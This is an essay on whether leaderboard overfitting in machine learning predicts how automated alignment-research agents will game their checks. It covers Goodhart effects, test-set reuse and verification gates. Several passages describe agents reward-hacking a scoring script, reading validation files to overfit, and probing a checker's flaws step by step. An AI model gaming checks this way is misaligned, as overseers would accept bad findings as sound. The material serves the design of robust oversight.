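# Machine-learning leaderboards and verification-gated alignment research: how far the comparison holds

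## What is being compared, and where can distortion enter?

A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their score on a shared test set. In machine learning, the organiser publishes a task (such as naming the object in a photograph), labelled examples to learn from and a scoring rule. The organiser also holds out further examples, which competitors do not see while they search for a method. Competitors submit programs, and a script scores them. The task, the data and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark.

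*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the decades before 1987 as a time when artificial intelligence research had rival theories of intelligence and no shared standard for choosing between them. Funders, most notably the American defence research agency DARPA, then steered the field towards well-specified tasks with clear metrics, an arrangement called the Common Task Framework. This allowed researchers to measure what systems do without settling what intelligence is.

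Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend. It includes running experiments on existing models, building tests for deception, attacking safeguards to find their weak points, and doing theoretical work on systems that do not exist yet. Alignment researchers find it hard to name a number that would measure their progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) illustrates this with an invented conversation in which an alignment researcher keeps rejecting an outsider's guesses about her job. She explains that it would be good to stop models from flattering users or cheating on coding tasks, but that both problems are test cases for a general solution. A fix for one that left the other untouched might not count as real progress.

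Laboratories want AI agents to do alignment research because they expect to need a lot of it quickly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that AI labour may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on slow and scarce humans. He adds that a system as good as the top human experts at alignment research should be easier to build safely than a superintelligence, and could then help make superintelligence safe. OpenAI adopted a similar plan in 2023, which Jan Leike described in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that a system this good was in sight. Such a system is usually called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), meaning an AI agent that proposes, runs and refines alignment experiments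 with little human direction.

### The argument from precedent

The argument from precedent is that machine-learning researchers optimised test scores, which shifted their research agenda towards what the tests could score, and that the same will happen to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which will also optimise scores and make more attempts. The resemblance is literal in places. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a set-up in which a fleet of agents submits a couple of hundred findings in about 16 hours, and a program scores each one on a held-out metric and posts the result to a leaderboard.

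Lotfi and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They argue that benchmarks favour work that can advance by small measurable steps. Someone with a new framework has to present the idea and, at the same time, match older methods that have been tuned for years. They add that alignment differs from tasks such as recognising a bird in a photograph, where the answer does not depend on who is asking and decades of use gave researchers some confidence that better scores meant real progress. In their view, people must work out the standards for alignment by deliberation, and nobody has shown that scores track progress there.

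One obvious objection is that benchmark culture also produced AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, and modern language models. Lotfi and colleagues answer that benchmarks selected among ideas that had survived for years without being favoured by benchmarks, and that success on capability questions is no evidence of success on alignment questions. This is a fair answer, but if the two kinds of question differ so much, failures on one don't simply carry over to the other either, so the argument needs a mechanism that both share.

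Some alignment researchers would welcome more scoring. Marks proposes that people who build tools for alignment auditing (investigating a model for hidden goals or bad tendencies) judge them by how often an auditing agent succeeds when using them. He points out that language-model researchers have long tried to reduce prediction error without the field becoming a contest to game it. Richard Ngo, replying to Marks's post, objects that great science comes from new concepts whose value existing metrics can't measure, and that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". Marks agrees with the quoted claim and disputes only that his metric must be a bad one.

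Another reply is that agents will push hard on any check they face, but some checks stay reliable under that pressure when a test score would not. Under a verification gate, a research output counts only if it passes a check that does not rely on trusting its author. A test score estimates quality from a sample of cases, whereas the strongest gates establish whether an output meets a stated requirement. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about automating the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof.

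### Goodhart's law

The argument from precedent relies on a mechanism usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact account. Someone who cannot observe a goal *G* directly selects on a proxy *M*, keeping only the options for which *M* exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

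- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selection for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A team that tries 200 training methods and keeps the one with the best score on a short honesty test has picked a method that is partly good and partly fortunate.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A lie detector that works on ordinary models may mean nothing on the strange model that a long search for low readings turns up.
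- Causal: an intervention moves the proxy without moving the goal. A researcher notices that honest models often admit uncertainty, trains a model to add "I may be wrong" to every answer, and raises its honesty score while it deceives as much as before.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of proxy. A research agent whose reward is the score finds the scoring script and feeds it whatever answers it accepts.

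To see how the regressional effect works, suppose that true quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. A method's expected quality, given its score, is then half the score, so a method that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician can discount high scores in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but cannot remove the noise that helped to pick the winner. Extremal effects are worse, since the change can be sharp and give little warning.

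The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. If very large gaps are not rare enough, a hard search tends to find them. "Goodhart drift" here means the growth of that gap as people or machines optimise the proxy.

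*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that its "regressional" case does not feel like what Goodhart was talking about. The objection to "regressional" is mostly about the word, but the breadth of "adversarial" matters for AARs. Manheim and Garrabrant include under it the case in which the person in charge gives an agent an incentive to raise the metric and the agent finds a cause of the metric that nobody had considered. An agent rewarded for the metric can do this without being hostile.

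### From the goal to the conclusion

A laboratory gets from what it wants to what it believes in six steps: setting a goal, choosing a problem, writing a specification, searching for a solution, checking it, and drawing a conclusion from many results. Suppose an AAR reports that a new training method makes a language model honest.

The goal is a model that does not deceive people, including when deception would do serious harm. "Honest" could mean that the model never asserts what it believes to be false, that it volunteers unwelcome facts, or that it never misleads by omission. If the staff settle on one meaning without noticing, all their later work will be based on it.

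Problem choice is the decision about which questions to work on. An agent that looks for quick feedback will tend to avoid studying whether a model would conceal its mistakes over a month-long project, because that is much harder to score than honesty on short factual questions. The resulting paper can be correct and still not address what the laboratory was worried about. People make the same choice for sensible reasons. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) aim their agents at failures such as deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks already measure them.

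The specification states precisely what an output must satisfy. Here it might be that the trained model gives false answers to fewer than 2 per cent of 1,000 questions to which it knows the answer. A model that declines to answer anything gives no false answers and so meets the specification. Counting the false answers, however carefully, would not reveal this problem.

The agent tries many variants during the search and keeps those that score well. If it sees the score each time, it can fit chance features of those 1,000 questions, which is called adaptive overfitting. How much this happened on real leaderboards is a historical question. The search can also spoil the experiment in ways a human would not think to look for. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model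 that it is being tested.

A checker, which may be a person, program or procedure, then tests whether the output meets the specification. A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes an output that does not meet it. In the honesty case, a second language model might grade the answers and accept a false one because it sounds confident. The fault here is in how the checker applies the requirement, which may itself be fine, unlike in the example about declining to answer, where the requirement was wrong.

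The last step combines this result with others to judge whether to deploy the model. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a model is safe but all depend on one shared assumption. To use invented numbers, if each paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. If all ten mislead whenever the shared assumption is false, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least 10 per cent. The conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if no single paper contains an error.

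### The three gates

Verification gates act mainly at the check, and three kinds recur in proposals for automated alignment research.

For a machine-checked proof, the researcher writes a claim and its proof in a formal language. A proof kernel, the small trusted program in a proof assistant such as Lean, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. This check does not depend on anyone's opinion of the author, but it covers only the formal statement. The result therefore depends on a faithful formalization, meaning a formal statement that expresses the intended informal claim.

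An adversarial verifier, such as an attacker, a red team or an opposing debater, is a checker rewarded for finding faults. An output passes when the verifier finds no serious fault, and a pass is informative to the extent that the verifier was able and willing to find such faults.

A held-out human audit is a judgement by people whose criteria and verdicts the researcher could not see during the search. It can cover qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. But auditors are expensive, and Marks notes that in auditing games they cannot play the same game afresh once they know the answer.

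### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a gate is available depends a good deal on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 post by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack such criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, and most can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say how. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. They cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiment and a new theory forced them to give it up.

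Their main examples from alignment are judging what an honesty test reveals about a model's real dispositions and combining correlated evidence into one safety assessment. They also mention steering a body of research. All three lie outside the search and the check, where a gate has least to verify. Ordinary benchmarks have a related gap. *Benchmarking real work* argues that they contain too few fuzzy tasks, because such tasks are hard to grade, and that this makes models look more capable than they are.

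Leike is more hopeful, although he concedes that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* he lists areas that already have a usable measure. For example, automated auditing measures the alignment of production models, and automated red-teaming measures progress on control, which means preventing harm even from a model that is working against its developers. For other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a grading rubric, let agents optimise against it, and keep fixing it until it is hard to cheat.

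A reader commenting on the post disputes that crisp and fuzzy tasks can be separated so neatly. An agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgement calls about what to plot, how to lay out the code and which patterns to mention. If crisp work involves fuzzy judgement throughout, a laboratory cannot realistically double-check every call, and a verification gate at the end will catch only the bad ones that leave a visible fault in the output.

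## How much did leaderboards distort machine-learning research?

Critics of leaderboards make two separate charges. The first is that years of reusing the same test sets led to adaptive overfitting. The second is that the scores measured the wrong things and drew researchers towards whatever had a score. Evidence on one charge has little bearing on the other, because a test set can stay statistically sound for a decade and still measure something nobody needs. Adaptive overfitting has turned out to be much milder than theory allows. There is better support for the complaint about what the scores measure, although it is less clear how far leaderboards caused the narrowing of research that critics describe.

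### What theory allows

A test score is trustworthy when the model does not depend on the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes how large the error can be when it does. If researchers choose *k* models without looking at any test scores and then test them all on *n* examples, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each new model depends on earlier scores, the error can reach √(*k* / *n*). On a yes-or-no test, a competitor could produce an error this large by submitting many random answer sheets, keeping those that beat chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined sheet would score well although nobody had learned anything about the task.

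The difference is large for ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Researchers usually report their scores on 50,000 of its images. For 1,000 models, and ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives an error of about 1 percentage point and the second gives about 14. Most of the well-known ImageNet models of that decade scored within 14 points of each other, so in the worst case their ranking could have been mostly noise.

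### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions, and then tested a decade of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress.

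Recht and colleagues point out that such a drop, which looks like heavy overfitting, could have three causes: chance, adaptation of the models to the old images, or harder new images. With test sets of this size, chance accounts for only about 1 point. Comparing a series of models helps separate the other two causes, which can't be done with a single model. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if adaptive overfitting caused the drop, it should have hurt them most, and progress on the new images should have levelled off.

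Newer models kept their lead over older ones when tested on new images. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, scored 56.5 per cent on the old ImageNet images and 44.0 on the new ones. The top model on the old images scored 82.9 and 72.2, so its lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 26.4 points to 28.2. On CIFAR-10, each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Rankings hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that scores dropped mainly because the new images were harder.

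The widening leads are strong evidence that little of the decade's progress was illusory. They don't rule out some adaptive overfitting, because a harder test tends to spread out models that score close together near the top of an easier one.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner measurement. It splits each test set into a public part, which feeds the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. When the split is random, neither part should be harder than the other, so a systematic gap between the two scores suggests adaptation. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions and looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In all but one of those 34, the public and private scores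 tracked each other closely across all submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were typically below 1 point.

Three competitions stood out, and each had an obvious defect. The organisers of one had not properly randomised the data split. Another had a public test set of only 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Even in competitions without such defects, Roelofs and colleagues found more discrepancies than chance would produce, so overfitting may well have been present, but it was small.

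Mania and colleagues offer one explanation. They took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. When a new model errs on the same images as earlier ones, its designer has few new chances to fit the test set by luck. But this reassurance depends on human researchers borrowing heavily from one another's designs, which an AI agent that makes hundreds of attempts in a day might not do.

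### AI research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested such agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They suspected that successful machine-learning strategies can be described briefly, and that a brief description is too short to encode the quirks of a test set. Agents make this testable because an experimenter can start a new one whose only information about an earlier run is in its prompt.

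In their set-up, an "explorer" agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model receives training data and some starter code. It edits the code, trains a model, asks for feedback from a validation set, and decides what to try next. The validation set stands in for the public leaderboard. A separate held-out set, which no agent sees, is used to measure how good the model really is. The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling and a reward model (a program that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer). The explorers were told to try a range of approaches and ran for up to several hundred rounds on a task. On all eight datasets, their validation and held-out scores stayed close to each other throughout.

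To test whether the strategies could be stated briefly, a second agent read the explorer's records and compressed its method into a note of 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A third agent then rebuilt the model from the note and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code. With a 32-token note, it came within 5 per cent of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had reached a new best. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents given a blank note only about matched the explorer's first attempt, so the notes did carry useful information. One recipe for training a language model, with about 30 non-standard choices, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

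Bertran and colleagues also restricted the explorer's feedback. Under a rule they call the ladder, the explorer received only one bit per attempt, indicating whether its latest model had beaten its best so far. (An earlier ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, gave a rounded score.) On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the held-out performance of explorers given full numerical scores.

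### The description-length bound

The ladder also comes with a guarantee, and the derivation is short. Take one model that somebody fixed before looking at the validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its validation score differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is the number of validation examples. Now suppose that the final model could be any one of *M* possibilities, each of them fixed in advance. The probability that at least one of the *M* scores is off by more than ε is at most *M* times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that one is willing to run, and solving for ε gives

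gap ≤ √( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

with probability at least 1 − δ.

*M* counts the models that the feedback could have led to, which may be far fewer than the models somebody could imagine. Once the training data and the explorer's random choices are fixed, what the explorer does depends only on the sequence of yes-or-no replies, so we can count the possible models by counting the possible sequences.

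Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and stopped after seven improvements. Their smallest validation set had 5,000 examples. They divided a total risk of 5 per cent equally among the seven improvements, so δ is 0.05/7 for each. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is nothing yet to beat, so there is only one possible history and the bound is √(ln 280 / 10,000), or about 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have fallen anywhere among the 49 later queries, which gives about 14 million possible histories. The bound is then √(ln(280 × 14 million) / 10,000), or about 4.7 points. The margin only roughly doubles because it depends on the logarithm of *M*, the number of possible histories.

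Without the ladder, the explorer would see its exact accuracy each time. Every reply could then take 5,001 values, and 50 rounds would allow roughly 5,001⁴⁹ histories. By the same formula, the guaranteed margin would be about 21 points, too wide to compare most models. The scores of the unrestricted explorers show that real searches don't come close to using all that freedom, but the guarantee has to allow for it.

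On the five classification datasets, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and Bertran and colleagues observed gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points. There is no comparable guarantee for the short notes. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, for example, counting every possible 32-token note gives a margin of about 19 points at 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues accept that this count is loose, and they note that it applies to the rebuilt model, not the explorer's own. The notes are good evidence for an explanation of why overfitting is rare, but they do not guarantee that it has not happened.

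### When the agents could open the file

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples and their labels, and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels to it. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out score.

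Fresh agents working from 128-token notes could not reproduce these gains. Treating failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64 genuine ones. The test is therefore useful for detecting overfitting, though it occasionally rejects a genuine result that is hard to summarise.

Agents that could query the validation set only through a controlled interface did not overfit noticeably, but agents that could read the file and were told to win did. This contrast is the most useful part of the study for anyone planning to automate research. The bound assumes that agents get information about the validation set only through the replies it counts. That assumption fails if an agent reads the file, or if the language model memorised the data during its original training. Bertran and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none, but they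 say that only data newer than the model would settle the matter.

### Tuning on the test set

Tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, on the test set used for the reported results breaks a textbook rule. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of breaking it in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). They trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 configurations, selected one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the test accuracy of the two.

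Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the average inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the type of model, and in 48 per cent of runs it was zero, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the average was between about 1.0 and 1.6 points. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on one of the rebuilt test sets from Recht's study, the advantage could not be distinguished from noise. The ranking of model types was identical on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places.

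These rankings hold when every team tunes on the test set equally, but the CIFAR-10 results show that they can change if only one team does. An older design called VGG scored 93.58 per cent with honest tuning, just behind a small ResNet at 93.61. With test-set tuning VGG scored 93.71, which would have put it ahead by 0.10 points, and leaderboard places are often decided by margins of that size.

Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, which does not learn from earlier scores, and they measured one search at a time. They say that more sophisticated search could overfit more, and that their figures do not include the effect of many groups reusing a test set for years. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies cover that repeated reuse better, but only for human competitors.

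### What the scores measure

The results so far don't address construct validity, which is whether a high score means what people take it to mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. Alignment benchmarks often had such targets, for example "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than one in ten tested models on complete tasks from real work.

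One of their examples shows how a sound test can mislead. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are large, and new questions from the same exam would not reveal this.

The percentages warrant some caution because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and because the review counts every published benchmark equally, including many that hardly anyone uses. Even so, the weaknesses are too common to blame on a few careless papers. Rebuilding a test set could not reveal them either, because a new test set built by the old method keeps the old definition.

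SWE-bench Verified is a prominent case from software engineering. It measures how well a model fixes real faults in open-source programs by running a set of tests on each fix. AI companies competed heavily on its 500 problems, which human developers had screened beforehand. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

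The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. On such a problem, a good programmer may fail while a model that remembers the published fix passes. Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score could reflect better memory as easily as better programming. OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so the flaw rate among the rest is probably lower. But these flaws occurred even though solutions were scored by running code, which is about as objective as benchmark scoring gets, because the fault lay in what the tests required.

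### A leaderboard with unequal access

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set. Visitors type any question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

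Publishing only the best score produces a regressional Goodhart effect even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These live trials are firmer evidence than the paper's simulation of the gain from private testing, which is reported inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

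Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena data helps a company train for the Arena. When they increased the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely follows the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

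The Arena result is consistent with the mild findings from Kaggle because the rules were different. Kaggle competitors all faced the same private test, and none could withdraw a bad final score. On the Arena, some companies could choose which score the public saw, and there was no sealed second test to expose the choice.

### Did benchmarks narrow the research agenda?

From 2015 to 2020, researchers within each task area relied on fewer and fewer datasets, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Many of the popular datasets came from a small number of elite institutions. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to a later summary by Koch (2023). *DataFinder* (2023), a paper on a system for recommending datasets, reports a similar pattern. In every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the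 five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used one driving dataset, KITTI.

It is harder to show that benchmarks caused this concentration, or that it narrowed the range of ideas as well as the range of datasets. Some concentration would occur even if nobody cared about rankings, because datasets are expensive to make and methods are easier to compare on the same one. Researchers could also try very different ideas on one dataset.

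Koch and Peterson (2024) make the causal case more directly in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They use interviews and computational analysis to trace how the field came to focus on ever-larger deep-learning models, and they give benchmarking a central role in that history. In their view, this focus has held back work on long-standing problems such as explaining what a model does, preventing ethical harms and reducing energy use. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a plausible mechanism. In most sciences, peer review and citation build agreement slowly and weigh several values. A benchmark replaces much of this process with a single score, which would put new frameworks at the disadvantage Lotfi and colleagues describe.

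This is reasonable evidence that benchmarks contributed to the spread of deep learning, since there is a mechanism and the history fits it, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. Deep learning also spread because it worked, suitable chips became cheap, and companies paid for it. All of this happened over the same years, and there is only one history of AI to study. Comparing subfields that adopted benchmarks early with those that adopted them late would help separate the causes, provided that the timing of adoption was unrelated to deep learning.

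Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Kaggle and the model-similarity studies, defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He writes that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. He says of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He counts the deep-learning revolution of the 2010s, which centred on ImageNet, as a triumph for them. Koch and Peterson also credit the approach with remarkable achievements, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests.

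The rebuilt ImageNet test supports Hardt on the point it addresses, because the models that did best on the old images also did better on new ones. But benchmark successes all come from problems that had benchmarks. They don't show what researchers would have found if the same money and talent had gone into questions nobody knew how to score, which is what Koch and Peterson's complaint is about.

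## Why might a sound check withstand pressure that a test score cannot?

Test scores stayed more reliable through years of competition than theory guaranteed, but each score was still an estimate. The argument for verification gates is that some checks do not rely on estimation.

### Estimates and guarantees

Suppose an AAR tries 100 training methods that have no effect and scores each on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each method should get about 50 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the methods make independent mistakes, the best of the 100 will on average score about 4 points above 50, and the best of a million nearly 8 points above. Picking the winner inflates the score even if the agent doesn't cheat.

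A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that fails the specification. Carlsmith gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. If someone claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two. The check is equally reliable whether the answer came from a mathematician or a hostile superintelligence, and no matter how many wrong pairs were tried first.

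The bound on test scores in the previous section gets looser as the number of models the search could have returned grows. A sound check's guarantee covers every possible output from the start, so it holds just as firmly for an answer that passes after a billion failed attempts.

A proof can also cover every case, whereas a test score covers only a sample. A program that handles 9,990 of 10,000 test inputs correctly may have a fault that an attacker can trigger at will. A proof that the program behaves correctly on all inputs rules out such a fault.

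A sound check guarantees only what its specification states. The pair 1 and 8,633 also passes the multiplication test, so to get a useful answer, the specification must require both numbers to exceed 1. Soundness helps much more when an agent looks for ways to fool the check than when the only danger is luck. In the latter case, it offers little advantage over a large test set, given how little adaptive overfitting researchers found on Kaggle.

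### When the checker makes mistakes

Few checkers are perfectly sound. Human reviewers miss things, and even proof checkers are programs that can have bugs. To see how much this matters, let *p* be the share of an agent's outputs that are good, and suppose that the checker accepts all of those. Let *e* be the false-acceptance rate, meaning the share of bad outputs that the checker also accepts. The bad share of what passes is then

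(1 − *p*)*e* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

If 1 per cent of 100,000 outputs are good, a checker that accepts every good output and has a false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent will pass 1,000 good outputs and 990 of the 99,000 bad ones. About half of the outputs it accepts are bad, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all outputs correctly. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, it would pass only about 10 bad outputs, or about 1 per cent of those it accepts.

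| Share of outputs that are good (*p*) | Bad share of what passes at *e* = 1% | at *e* = 0.1% | at *e* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A checker's usefulness depends on how small *e* is compared with *p*. A checker that works well for an agent that often succeeds may be nearly useless for one that rarely does, so the hardest problems need the strictest checkers. If someone asks an agent to prove a false statement, *p* is zero and any proof that passes is invalid.

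Rejecting good outputs does less damage than accepting bad ones. A stricter checker might reject 90 per cent of good outputs but cut false acceptances from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. With *p* at 1 per cent, the share of accepted outputs that are bad would fall from 50 to 9 per cent. The agent would need ten times as many attempts for each good result, but a laboratory can run more attempts by using more computing power.

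A second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each accept 1 per cent of bad outputs and their mistakes are independent, 0.01 per cent of bad outputs will pass both. But if the second checker accepts a tenth of the bad outputs that the first accepts, 0.1 per cent will pass both, ten times as many.

More attempts raise the chance that at least one bad output gets through, even though the expected bad share stays the same. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent bad attempts passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 10,000 attempts it is almost certain. A laboratory can tolerate a few bad findings when it is looking for trends across hundreds. If it will deploy a model on the strength of one accepted safety argument, it cannot tolerate that argument being bad, and it should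 want to know how many versions were rejected first.

### Searching for the checker's flaws

The calculation treats *e* as a fixed property of the checker, but *e* also depends on who submits the work. Carlsmith compares this to code review, where a manager may catch every innocent bug but miss one that an employee hid on purpose. Similarly, the usual tests of a solar cell may be adequate partly because an ordinary company made the cell. A laboratory that measures its checker's error rate on honest mistakes therefore learns little about how the checker will perform against an agent trying to get past it.

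Suppose a checker has one flaw, which appears only when an output has a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features. Random attempts will hit that combination about once in a million tries. If the checker returns a score that rises with each correct feature, an agent can change one feature at a time and find the flaw in about 20 tries. An agent that can read the checker's code may need only one try. This is a reason to show agents only a pass or fail and to keep them from reading the code.

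An agent that has found the flaw can also reuse it. The false-acceptance rate then climbs towards 100 per cent on every task where the trick works, which does not happen when errors are independent. With *p* at 1 per cent, 99 per cent of what passes is bad, the same as with no checker.

An agent need not be hostile to exploit a check, because training that rewards acceptance makes whatever gets accepted more common, including tricks the agent found by accident. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes training on a check from using it for validation, where developers consult it only after training. Validation puts less pressure on the check but doesn't remove it, since a laboratory that discards and retrains a model each time it fails is still searching for one that passes, though more slowly.

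### What Carlsmith would automate first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, such as a language model's prediction error. Biology and physics mostly lack such a number, but researchers can still use experiments and mathematics to rule out bad ideas, and experts often come to agree. In philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and disagreements persist. He calls this last kind conceptual research. The label depends on how people can check the work. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it does not count because it made testable predictions.

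Much alignment research is already experimental. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned. Experimenters can inspect a model's internals and run tests at computer speed, often cheaply, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Deciding which threats to plan for, or whether the evidence is enough to make a case for safety, is more conceptual. Carlsmith would start with the experimental work because people have a good record of judging that kind of science. He is cautiously optimistic that this work will be enough to produce an AI that matches top human experts at all alignment research, including the conceptual part. He doesn't think this is circular, since people could build an AI physicist without first doing much new physics.

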